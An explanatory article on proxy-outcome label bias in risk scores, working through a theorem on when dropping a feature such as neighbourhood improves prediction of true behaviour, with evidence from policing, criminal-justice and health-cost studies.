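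The reduced and full models and their scores on arrests are the same in both worlds, so a builder could not work out which world they were in by collecting more arrest data or testing on held-out arrests. They need some outside knowledge of how neighbourhood is related to behaviour and to the chance of arrest. They could then apply the general condition that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove, or fit a measurement model of how behaviour and policing together produce arrests.

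### Felony cases with simulated reoffending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also use real data on people arrested for a felony in one large US county between 2013 and 2019. They keep the 25,918 cases in which the records identify the person as Black or non-Hispanic white. Their reduced model predicts rearrest from age and the number of previous arrests, much as many widely used risk tools do. The full model adds whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

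The features and the rearrests are real. The true outcome is not, because nobody has a record of which of these people committed further crimes. The researchers therefore simulated it, assuming that each person reoffends with probability

Pr(B₁ = 1) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + A₀/2 + ρZ),

where A₀ is now the actual number of previous arrests, Z is 1 for a high-policing area and 0 otherwise, and logit⁻¹ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They chose the first three terms to approximate a regression of real rearrests on age and past arrests. The last term is an assumption, which they varied by trying values of ρ from −2 to 2.

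Outside the high-policing areas, the formula gives a 30-year-old with two previous arrests a 43 per cent chance of reoffending, whatever the value of ρ. In a high-policing area, the same person's chance is 21 per cent if ρ = −1 and 67 per cent if ρ = 1.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks people who reoffend above those who do not. Both models' AUCs were between roughly 68 and 74 per cent. The reduced model was more accurate when ρ was negative, and the full model only when ρ was sufficiently positive.

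ρ compares people of the same age with the same number of arrests. Because it conditions on arrests, which are a collider, it is not the effect of living in a high-policing area. If an area has no effect on behaviour but the police there make more arrests, ρ will tend to be negative, just as Z had a negative weight in the model trained on behaviour. So a builder who thinks crime has nothing to do with location still has good reason to expect a negative ρ.

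The simulation is a sensible way to test how much a decision depends on the assumed value of ρ, but it provides no evidence about the true value, because the researchers chose each value themselves. It also favors past arrests as a predictor, because the simulated crimes depend on them about as strongly as real rearrests do. The label "high policing" is based on arrest counts, which may be high in a district because it has more police or because it has more crime. If crime is the main reason, ρ could well be positive. Deciding between these explanations requires studies that compare arrests or police stops with an independent measure of offending.

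### Drug arrests in Seattle

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research on drug dealing in Seattle to support the claim that place affects arrests. Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, found that 64 per cent of the people arrested there for delivering drugs were Black. They attributed the disparity to police focusing on crack cocaine, prioritising outdoor sales, and concentrating in racially mixed parts of the city.

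*Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett, 2004), an earlier and more detailed report on the same arrests, compares two open-air drug markets. Beckett wrote it for a public defenders' organisation that planned to submit it in a case against people charged with drug offences, but describes its conclusions as independent. On Capitol Hill, where most dealers were white, observers counted 102 deliveries in 40 hours. Downtown, where the market was more racially mixed, they counted 690 in 60 hours, or about 4.5 times as many per hour. Yet between January 1999 and April 2001 the police made 18 planned arrests for delivery in the Capitol Hill market's census tracts and 548 in the downtown tract, a ratio of about 30 to 1.

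Taken at face value, these figures mean that a delivery downtown was about seven times as likely to lead to an arrest. The estimate is rough because the observers watched the markets for only 100 hours in total, in 2002, after the arrests were made. But the choice of hours is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The gap is direct evidence of a large α, at least for this offence in this city.

The focus on crack contributed much more to the racial disparity than the concentration of police downtown did. Crack accounted for about a third of outdoor drug deals but 74 per cent of planned arrests for delivery, and 79 per cent of the people arrested for delivering it were Black. Black people made up 64.5 per cent of planned arrests in the downtown precinct and 67.4 per cent elsewhere. Beckett concludes that spreading the same number of arrests evenly across the city, with no other change, would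 not have reduced the disparity.

Dropping the neighbourhood from a model would probably leave much of the distortion in place if the model still used the type of drug in a person's past charges. A builder might miss this after reading only the summary of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' paper, which mentions the geographic concentration of police.

The comparison by race depends on knowing who delivers drugs, and the evidence about that is stronger for heroin than for crack. Beckett's main source was a 2002 survey of people at needle exchanges, 553 of whom described 909 drug purchases. They reported a Black dealer in about 7 per cent of heroin purchases, but 16 per cent of the people arrested for delivering heroin were Black. This is reasonably good evidence of a disparity in heroin arrests. For crack, which produced most of the arrests, only 32 respondents reported a purchase, and 47 per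 cent of those purchases involved a Black dealer. Needle exchanges are a poor place to survey crack buyers because crack is usually smoked.

Beckett's 2008 follow-up, also titled *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, found the same pattern in arrests from 2005 and 2006. Black people made up 67 per cent of those arrested for delivering serious drugs, but an estimated 14 to 28 per cent of those who delivered them. Downtown, a Black person delivering drugs was 13.6 times as likely to be arrested as a white person delivering drugs there. If the estimates are even roughly right, removing a defendant's neighbourhood from a model would still leave a large distortion in the arrest record.

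The criminologist Michael Smith and co-authors reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Seattle by using citizens' drug-related calls to the police as the standard of comparison instead. Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Michael Smith* summarises their study. Across the city, Black people were about 1.5 times less likely to be arrested than white people, while downtown the rates were nearly identical. The researchers attribute the disparities in drug arrests more to location than to race or police bias.

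The disagreement is largely about which measure should stand in for drug dealing. Calls to the police are also a proxy, and they depend on what residents can see, whom they find suspicious and whether they trust the police enough to phone. If callers report Black dealers more readily than white ones, arrests can match the calls perfectly while both differ from the actual pattern of dealing. Surveys and direct observation come closer to the behaviour itself, but they cover fewer people and miss indoor sales or particular drugs. Direct observation seems the better standard for estimating how arrests differ from offending, though much more of it would be needed. Both groups of researchers did find much more enforcement downtown than on Capitol Hill.

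### Speeding

Speeding is one of the few offences that researchers can measure almost completely, because drivers' phones record how fast they go whether or not a police officer is watching. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, used about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten American cities. They calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres per hour above the limit in each police beat, then compared these shares with records of nearly 800,000 speeding stops.

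The share of time spent speeding had almost no correlation with the share of residents who were not white (r = 0.04). But in every city, areas with 10 per cent of the population had between 56 and 76 per cent of the speeding stops.

After adjusting for driving time and speeding, Cai and colleagues found that a beat with 75 per cent non-white residents had about 20 per cent more speeding stops, on average across the cities, than a beat with 75 per cent white residents. The difference varied widely between cities. Their estimates imply almost three times as many stops in the mostly non-white beat in Mesa, Arizona, but about 45 per cent fewer in Houston. A second source of driving data gave a similar spread between cities and a somewhat higher average.

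This is the best evidence that place affects a person's police record independently of their behaviour. The distortion can run in either direction, so someone building a model in Houston who corrected for the pattern in Mesa would make the error worse.

The results do not fully match the worked example, in which Z, the level of enforcement, has no relationship with behaviour. Cai and colleagues found that behaviour was unrelated to a neighbourhood's racial composition, but they also found that police stopped more drivers where there was more speeding. For each standard deviation of additional speeding within a city, the number of stops for a given amount of driving was about 70 per cent higher. Enforcement therefore carried some information about offending. The telematics data are also limited because the drivers were not a random sample and some of the stops took place years before the trips.

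Cai and colleagues did not know the race of the drivers whose speeds they measured, but Aggarwal and colleagues did in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025). They matched the locations and speeds of 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida to official citation records. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to be cited than white drivers travelling at the same speed. Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports that their fines were also 34 per cent higher and that the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove.

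Unlike the Seattle studies, the Florida study measures the behaviour of the same people whose citations it counts, which is an important strength. But its subject is narrower because, as the commentary *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025) points out, it covers enforcement by a single agency, the Florida Highway Patrol. Speeding is also an offence for which officers choose whom to stop. Some criminologists have argued that arrests are a much better measure of offending for serious violence, where police have less discretion and often learn of the crime from a victim.

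### Violent offences

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that argument with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Because the records include incidents that did not lead to an arrest, they could calculate the share of known offences that did.

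The case for trusting these arrests rests mainly on victim surveys, in which the racial make-up of violent offenders roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Fogliato and colleagues accept this but point out that some offences can be more likely than others to lead to an arrest even when the averages match. For every type of crime in their data, white offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, and the chance of arrest varied more between types of crime than between races.

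| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the racial gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by white offenders, which contributed to a statewide gap of 20 percentage points. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

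For someone building a risk score for all of Tennessee, this is close to the two-person story. The same number of arrests for assault probably represents more assaults in Memphis than in Nashville. If people in the two cities were equally likely to reoffend, a model that used the city as a feature and was trained on rearrests would give lower scores to people in Memphis, even though the same record should count for more there. Fogliato and colleagues expect scores trained on rearrests to underestimate the risk of reoffending in the city with fewer arrests per offence. Leaving out the city would reduce this error but not eliminate it, because past arrests would still undercount past assaults in Memphis.

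Police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates for violent crime, the reverse of what one would expect from the Seattle drug arrests, even though they had more officers per resident. They also had higher crime rates, and about the same number of officers per incident as other agencies. A heavy police presence therefore does not always make an arrest for a given offence more likely. In the linear model, α would then be negative. If β = 0, this reverses the example, so the model trained on arrests gives Z a negative weight when it should be positive, and leaving Z out is still better. But the higher crime rates in these places suggest that β is not zero, which makes the benefit of leaving out location much less certain.

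Fogliato and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the lower arrest rates. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims. Residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Agencies may also record crimes differently. If some fail to report incidents that did not lead to an arrest, their arrest rates will look too high, and part of the gap between cities could come from these differences in reporting.

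In a regression that held the circumstances of the crime constant, white offenders had slightly higher odds of arrest for assault and clearly higher odds for robbery. But the estimates changed with the sample, and for some crimes with Black victims they changed sign, so the regression did not isolate the effect of race either. The researchers conclude that no single number describes how race affects the chance of arrest. Correcting arrest data with one racial adjustment could easily make the scores worse.

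Arrest rates also differ by type of crime. Only about a quarter of the rapes in the data led to an arrest, compared with more than half of the aggravated assaults, so a score trained on rearrests can underestimate the danger from someone likely to commit another sex offence. Leaving out location would not correct this. Fogliato and colleagues suggest predicting the crime of interest separately, as some existing tools do for violence between partners.

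None of these studies gives the value of ρ for the felony cases. Police records of violent crime contain only the offences the police know about, and according to a national survey, victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019. The records also have no identifiers for offenders, so researchers cannot use them to follow a person from one offence to the next. Fogliato and colleagues see more promise in combining the records with studies in which people report their own crimes, such as Pathways to Desistance, which followed young offenders in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. It is uncertain whether that study's results would hold for older defendants or in other counties.

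## The general condition for leaving a feature out

In the arrest model, adding the neighbourhood lowered the error in predicting behaviour in one world and raised it in another, although the arrest records were the same in both. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a two-term equation that covers both worlds and any other combination of true outcome, proxy and features. A model builder can calculate the first term from the records but usually needs another source for the second.

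### The change in error from adding a feature

Write F for the full model's prediction, E[Y′ | X, Z], and R for the reduced model's prediction, E[Y′ | X]. Both models train on the proxy Y′, but we want to compare their errors on the true outcome Y. Theorem 1 of the paper is

E[(F − Y)²] − E[(R − Y)²] = G − 2C,

where

G = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]

C = E[Cov(F, Y | X)].

G is the gain in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. C is an average *conditional covariance*. It is positive if, among cases with the same X, those with higher full-model predictions tend to have higher true outcomes. Adding Z makes predictions of the true outcome worse when G − 2C is above zero.

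The proof by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues takes three steps. The first is to multiply out the squares. Since E[Y²] appears in both errors, it cancels, and the difference is

(E[F²] − E[R²]) − 2(E[FY] − E[RY]).

The second step uses the fact that R is the average of F among cases with the same X. In each such group, the average of F² exceeds R² by the variance of F. Averaged over the groups, this excess is E[Var(F | X)], which equals G by the law of total variance.

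The third step is to compare the means of FY and RY. Within a group, R is constant and equal to the mean of F, so the mean of RY is the mean of F times the mean of Y. Subtracting this from the mean of FY gives the covariance of F and Y within the group, and averaging these covariances over the groups gives C.

The proof assumes only that the outcomes have finite variance, and it needs no causal assumptions. Z can be one feature or a group of features.

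If the proxy is the true outcome, C equals G and the change in error is −G, which is the old result that more information cannot increase error. Proposition 1 shows that the change is also −G for a proxy Y′ = Y + S, where S is noise independent of all the features.

The noise may depend on the kept features, as long as Z does not help to predict S once X is known. For example, if the records of everyone over 60 were too low by the same amount, that would not justify dropping neighbourhood from a model that already used age. Label bias is a reason to leave a feature out only if the error varies with that feature among cases that are otherwise alike.

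### Opposite signs

Corollary 1 gives a simpler test for a single feature Z when the full model is linear in it, so that F = f(X) + cZ for some constant c. The two terms then become

G = c · E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

C = c · E[Cov(Y, Z | X)].

C is negative when, among cases with the same X, Z rises with the proxy but falls as the true outcome rises, or the reverse. Leaving Z out then lowers the error. Leaving Z out also lowers the error when Z has no covariance with the true outcome, as long as the full and reduced models differ.

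In the arrest model with β = 0, neighbourhood has a conditional covariance of 0.310 with future arrests and −0.064 with future behaviour. The signs are opposite, so the model should leave neighbourhood out.

Like ρ in the felony cases, the covariance with behaviour is calculated among people with the same arrest record, not across whole neighbourhoods. If β is 0.05, heavily policed areas have slightly more crime overall, but the conditional covariance is still negative (−0.026).

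### Less than half the covariance

Opposite signs are sufficient for leaving a feature out, but they are not necessary. Z can be related to the true outcome in the same direction as to the proxy, but so weakly that using it still does harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues stop at the sign rule, but their equation also gives the exact boundary. Substituting the linear expressions for G and C into G − 2C > 0 shows that Z should go whenever

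E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] / E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] < 1/2,

provided that the proxy and the true outcome are on the same scale.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose that everyone in a group has the same X, and that half have Z = 0 and half have Z = 1. The recorded outcome occurs in 30 per cent of people with Z = 0 and 50 per cent of people with Z = 1. The full model predicts 30 and 50 per cent for these two sets of people, and the reduced model predicts 40 per cent for everyone.

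| True rates (Z = 0, Z = 1) | Difference, relative to the proxy's | Full model is wrong by | Reduced model is wrong by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32%, 48% | 0.8 | 2 points | 8 points |
| 35%, 45% | 0.5 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 38%, 42% | 0.2 | 8 points | 2 points |

The reduced model always understates a real difference between the halves, because it predicts no difference. The full model overstates it if the proxy does. When the true difference is less than half the recorded one, the overstatement is the larger error. The overall level doesn't affect this comparison. If the true rates were 55 and 65 per cent, both models' predictions would be far too low, but the models would still be equally accurate.

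The rule has another form that may be easier to think about. Let S = Y′ − Y be the error in the proxy, and suppose Z is positively related to the proxy among cases with the same X. The ratio is below one half exactly when

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] < E[Cov(S, Z | X)].

In other words, Z should go if it is more strongly related to the mistakes in the record than to the true outcome.

The covariance formulas in the paper's supplement give the values below for the arrest model, with α, γ and δ still set to 0.4.

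| β | Conditional covariance with arrests | Conditional covariance with behaviour | Ratio | Change in error on behaviour from adding Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | −0.064 | −0.21 | +0.162 |
| 0.1 | 0.327 | 0.010 | 0.03 | +0.124 |
| 0.2 | 0.339 | 0.077 | 0.23 | +0.081 |
| 0.3 | 0.346 | 0.136 | 0.39 | +0.035 |
| 0.4 | 0.349 | 0.185 | 0.53 | −0.011 |
| 0.6 | 0.337 | 0.252 | 0.75 | −0.095 |

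The covariance with behaviour changes sign at a β of about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out remains better until β reaches about 0.38. Since β is a correlation here, its square is the share of the variation in behaviour that neighbourhood accounts for. By the exact rule, leaving neighbourhood out is therefore better until that share reaches 14 per cent. The sign rule applies only below 1 per cent, so it gives a builder no answer over most of that range.

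### Distorted proxies and distorted features

In the arrest model, policing distorts both future arrests, which are the proxy, and past arrests, which are a kept feature. Changing the equations so that policing affects only past or only future arrests separates the two effects. β stays at 0 in the table.

| What policing distorts | Conditional covariance with the proxy | Conditional covariance with behaviour | Change in error on behaviour from adding Z |
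|---|---|---|---|
| Future arrests only | 0.400 | 0 | +0.160 |
| Past and future arrests | 0.310 | −0.064 | +0.162 |
| Past arrests only | −0.026 | −0.064 | −0.003 |

When policing distorts only future arrests, neighbourhood carries no information about behaviour, and everything the full model learns from it is error. The umbrella diary is another example. Leaving the feature out loses no useful information, because a model trained on the true outcome would not use it either.

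When policing also distorts past arrests, as in the original model, neighbourhood carries information about behaviour but gets a weight with the wrong sign. Leaving it out is still better than using it with that weight, although a better model could use it to correct for the distortion.

If policing distorts only past arrests, neighbourhood should stay in the model. The future arrest record is then accurate apart from random noise, so training produces the right correction. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about error in an input, which it calls feature bias. As long as the outcome is accurate, adding group membership lets the model learn how to weight a distorted feature for each group. The improvement in the table is tiny because past arrests are a weak predictor in this version of the model.

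Zanger-Tishler and colleagues changed their description of when including a feature is likely to reduce accuracy. In both versions of their abstract, the feature is only weakly correlated with the true outcome. In the 2023 preprint, the feature and the true outcome are also both direct causes of "the remaining features", which describes the distortion of past arrests. In the published abstract, they are instead both direct causes of "the proxy outcome", which describes the distortion of future arrests.

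The published wording is a better guide than the preprint's to when a feature should be left out. Read loosely, the preprint's description also fits the last row of the table, where the feature should be kept. But the preprint's wording does explain why the covariances have opposite signs. If no kept feature is distorted, even a slightly positive β makes both covariances positive, and the sign rule no longer applies. For example, if policing distorts only future arrests and β is 0.1, the ratio is 0.21, and only the one-half rule shows that neighbourhood should still be left out.

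### Limits of the condition

The theorem assumes unlimited data. When the sample is small, a feature that barely passes the one-half rule may still be better left out because of overfitting.

The corollary also assumes that the feature's effect is linear, which may not be true in boosted trees and neural networks. The theorem still applies to these models if the full model's prediction replaces Z. Leaving the feature out is then more accurate if C is less than half of G.

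Squared error and ranking can also favour different models. In the arrest model, where all the variables are normally distributed, the prediction more strongly correlated with behaviour ranks people better. This is the reduced model when β is below about 0.28 and the full model when β is higher. Between 0.28 and 0.38, the full model ranks people better but has the larger squared error, because it exaggerates the differences between neighbourhoods. A court that only wants to pick out the riskiest tenth of defendants might reasonably keep neighbourhood as a feature when β is in that range. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same general pattern with AUC in their felony data but did not prove a theorem about it.

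Units create a related difficulty. If the proxy is dollars of spending and the true outcome is a number of illnesses, the squared gap between them is meaningless until they are converted to the same units, and the ratio of the covariances depends on the conversion. The one-half rule therefore requires a common scale. The signs of the covariances do not depend on the conversion, so opposite signs are a reason to leave a feature out on any scale.

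The test is also limited to one feature given a particular set of others. The errors on behaviour for β = 0.3 show how much the choice of those others can matter.

| Features used to predict arrests | Error on behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.958 |
| Past arrests | 0.900 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.936 |

Adding neighbourhood improves a model with no other features but harms one that already uses past arrests. After dropping any feature, a model builder has to test the remaining ones again. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 disputed features have more than a million subsets.

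The better of two models can still be biased. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) point out that both models in the arrest example make errors correlated with neighbourhood. At β = 0, the full model overpredicts behaviour by an average of 0.40, and the reduced model by 0.09, for people in an area where policing is one standard deviation above average.

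### What the records can and cannot supply

A builder can estimate G and the covariance of Z with the proxy, because they involve only recorded quantities, but cannot estimate the covariance of Z with the true outcome. The available estimates still narrow what the builder needs to know about the missing covariance. In the arrest model with β = 0, the regression weight on neighbourhood is 0.37, so the builder only needs to know whether its weight in a model of behaviour would be above half that, 0.185.

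Collecting more records of the same kind will not answer this question. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves a similar result about choosing the best of several options using proxy scores that may be biased. For any method that uses only the scores, there are two situations in which the data are identical but the best option differs. Telling them apart requires human audits of the true outcome.

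Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest finding the true outcome for a subset of people when finding it for everyone would cost too much. With enough true outcomes, the builder could train on them instead of the proxy. A subset too small to train a model can still be large enough to compare two models.

One way to make the comparison is to regress the true outcome on F − R across the people in the subset. The slope estimates C/G, so a slope below one half means that Z should be left out. In the arrest model with β = 0, about 80 people would be enough for the difference in squared error to be twice its standard error. With β = 0.3, it would take about 1,800 people, but the choice would also matter much less.

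The slope can also guide a compromise between including and excluding the feature. With β = 0.3, the slope is 0.39, and adding 39 per cent of F − R to the reduced model's prediction gives an error of 0.875, compared with 0.900 for the reduced model and 0.936 for the full model.

The subset should be a random sample. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* shows that if the scores determine which cases to audit, simple estimates can remain biased no matter how many cases are audited. A hospital that checked only its high-scoring patients for undetected illness could have this problem.

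If nobody can observe the true outcome, a model's builder can simulate it under a range of assumptions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did for the felony cases, and see which assumptions favor leaving the feature out. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) also recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis when a proxy is unavoidable. It warns that a model can appear to pass a fairness check only because the check uses the same biased outcome the model was trained on.

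Mikhaeil and colleagues use assumptions about the unobserved relationships more directly, in a measurement model. For the arrest example, they gave it *priors* (distributions expressing what the analyst believes before seeing the data) centred on the correct values of β and γ. The measurement model was more accurate than both the full and reduced models at every value of β, and nearly as accurate as a model trained on behaviour itself.

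They then gave the model wrong values of β and γ. Either mistake made it less accurate, and getting β right mattered most for avoiding systematic errors by neighbourhood. β is also the value that builders of risk scores are least likely to know, so the method's success with the correct value offers little reassurance. But the method does require them to state their assumptions, and Mikhaeil and colleagues rightly say that choosing between the full and reduced models depends on the same unknown relationship.

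Knowing how an outcome comes about is sometimes enough to settle the missing half. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that the original theorem comes with no method for choosing which features to remove, and they offer one for university admissions. If admissions officers judge applicants almost entirely on a known list of criteria, then among applicants who are alike on those criteria, nothing else in the file should be correlated with the officers' true judgement. C is then zero, and adding the rest of the file raises the error by G.

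Islev and colleagues tested the theorem by adding a known bias to real admissions scores, and the difference in error they measured was close to the one the theorem predicted. This confirms the arithmetic, but the argument for C = 0 still requires a nearly complete list of what the officers reward. If they reward something that isn't on the list, other parts of the file may contain useful information.

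Zanger-Tishler and colleagues offer a looser rule, which is to be especially cautious about features that do not seem directly relevant to the risk. Such features often add little to predictions of the true outcome and are more likely to make them worse. This seems a sensible default, though the neighbourhood feature in the last row of the distortion table would be an exception.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong outcome

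*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that does not require the true outcome. The test borrows the idea of *discriminant validity* from psychology, where a questionnaire designed to measure depression should not measure anxiety instead. The analyst names one or more permissible proxies for the true outcome, and an impermissible outcome. For success in law school, the proxies could be grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible outcome could be race. The model passes if it predicts the permissible proxies significantly better than the impermissible outcome.

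The procedure first converts the model's scores into probabilities by fitting a logistic curve on held-out cases, separately for each outcome. It then calculates each person's loss on each outcome, which is how far the predicted probability was from what happened. If there is one permissible proxy, a signed-rank test compares each person's loss on the proxy with their loss on the impermissible outcome. If there are several proxies, the procedure ranks each person's losses and checks whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than it would if the outcomes were shuffled.

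The starting assumption is that the model fails. This limits the chance of wrongly passing a bad model, usually to 5 per cent, but it also makes a failure inconclusive. The model may be predicting the impermissible outcome, or the sample may be too small to show that it isn't.

Coston applied the test to a logistic regression that used LSAT scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91 per cent of the students. A second model, trained adversarially to remove information about race, also failed. Both models would have passed without the conversion to probabilities.

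The 91 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 per cent of the students in the data were white. After the conversion, even an uninformative score would give every student a 93 per cent chance of being white and about a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades. The prediction of race would have the smaller loss for every white student. Calibrating each outcome separately does not remove this advantage.

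The AUCs are better evidence because they don't depend on how common an outcome is. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades. Coston's concern about the model therefore seems justified, though the test may exaggerate it.

The second application examined COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, using data from Broward County, Florida. Coston used rearrest within two years as the permissible proxy, but stressed that it is a poor one. The two impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. Coston used the age outcome to check whether the score did more than pick out young defendants.

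COMPAS narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. It also failed for age, with a p-value close to 1, but fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, so the base rate may again explain part of the result. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for age.

Coston acknowledges that a model can pass this test by accurately predicting a bad proxy. The arrest model shows another limit if we treat the level of policing as the impermissible outcome and compare correlations. At β = 0, the full model's prediction has a correlation of 0.99 with policing and 0.41 with future arrests. For the reduced model, the correlations are 0.40 and 0.22. Both models predict policing better than arrests, so this comparison would raise concerns about both, even though one predicts behaviour much better than the other. The correlations are also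 the same in the world where adding the neighbourhood improves predictions of behaviour.

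## Medical spending and recorded diagnoses as stand-ins for illness

Courts have no record of undetected crime, so researchers who study arrest scores have to simulate or estimate it from other sources. Hospitals have more complete records of illness, including blood tests, repeat visits and dates of death as well as diagnoses and bills. Researchers have used these records to check what a model trained on a medical proxy actually predicts.

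### Recorded strokes

A stroke appears in a hospital's records only if the patient seeks help, a doctor suspects a stroke and orders the right tests, and someone enters the diagnosis. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) used a hospital's data on emergency patients to predict strokes from the patients' medical histories. The top predictors included accidental injury, a breast finding, screening for colon cancer and sinusitis.

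Each of the four items on that list usually enters a patient's history because the patient went to a doctor, and few doctors would consider any of them a cause of stroke. Someone who sees a doctor about blocked sinuses or has a routine colon test is probably also more likely to seek care when an arm feels numb for an hour, so more of that person's strokes will be diagnosed.

Suppose that 90 of 10,000 people who had colon screening last year go on to have a stroke, compared with 100 of 10,000 people who were not screened. If doctors diagnose 80 per cent of the strokes in the screened group but only 60 per cent in the other, the records will contain 72 strokes among screened people and 60 among the rest. A model trained on these records would rate screened people as 20 per cent more likely to have a stroke, when they are 10 per cent less likely. Screening is associated with more recorded strokes,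 the proxy, but fewer actual strokes, so the model should leave it out.

To check for this pattern in real records, a researcher would have to know how screening relates to actual strokes, because the opposite-sign rule depends on that relationship. A hospital can count deaths without diagnosing anything, but death from any cause is a different outcome from stroke. Doctors seldom offer routine colon screening to people who are already seriously ill, so screened patients would die less often even if the hospital recorded every stroke correctly. People who seek help quickly may also survive strokes that would have killed them at home.

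Research on missed diagnoses gives some idea of how much of the error arises in the emergency department. UCLA Health's *How often are heart attack and stroke diagnoses missed* describes a study of more than 1.5 million patients diagnosed with a cardiovascular emergency between 2007 and 2014. All were on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The researchers estimated that emergency departments had missed 4.1 per cent of the strokes. Missed diagnoses were slightly more common among women, poorer patients, patients under 65 and those with chronic conditions.

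If these figures are typical, emergency doctors' mistakes are too rare to explain much label bias. The figures also don't fully fit the idea that frequent contact with doctors leads to diagnosis, because people with chronic conditions see doctors often. But the study includes only people who were eventually diagnosed. It would leave out someone who had a mild stroke, stayed at home and recovered, and the habit of seeking care probably matters most in such cases.

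"Moral hazard", in the title of Mullainathan and Obermeyer's paper, is the economists' term for people's tendency to use more care when insurance pays for it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models trained on health records can reproduce and even magnify existing errors in human judgement. This could happen if a hospital gives extra brain scans to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a recorded stroke. Many of these patients will be heavy users of care, and the scans will find some strokes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The next model will then learn an even stronger link between using care and having a stroke.

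They also point out that features in health data, as well as outcomes, contain errors. A file with no mention of high blood pressure may belong to a healthy person or to someone who hasn't had a check-up in ten years. Like past arrests in the crime example, a past diagnosis reflects both the person's condition and how closely anyone was looking.

### A risk score trained on cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use algorithms to decide who should get a place. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm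 used to manage the health of populations*.

The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It does not use race. The large academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

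Obermeyer and colleagues studied the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

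Blood pressure readings and lab tests led to the same conclusion. At a given score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. These measurements depend less on a doctor's judgement than a count of diagnoses does, although a patient still has to come in for the test.

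The score predicted cost fairly but understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients, because the hospital's Black patients had lower medical costs than equally sick White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Comparing average costs would have hidden this gap, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They had more active conditions on average (1.9 against 1.2).

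Black patients also received different kinds of care, with fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, childcare and inflexible jobs, along with distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

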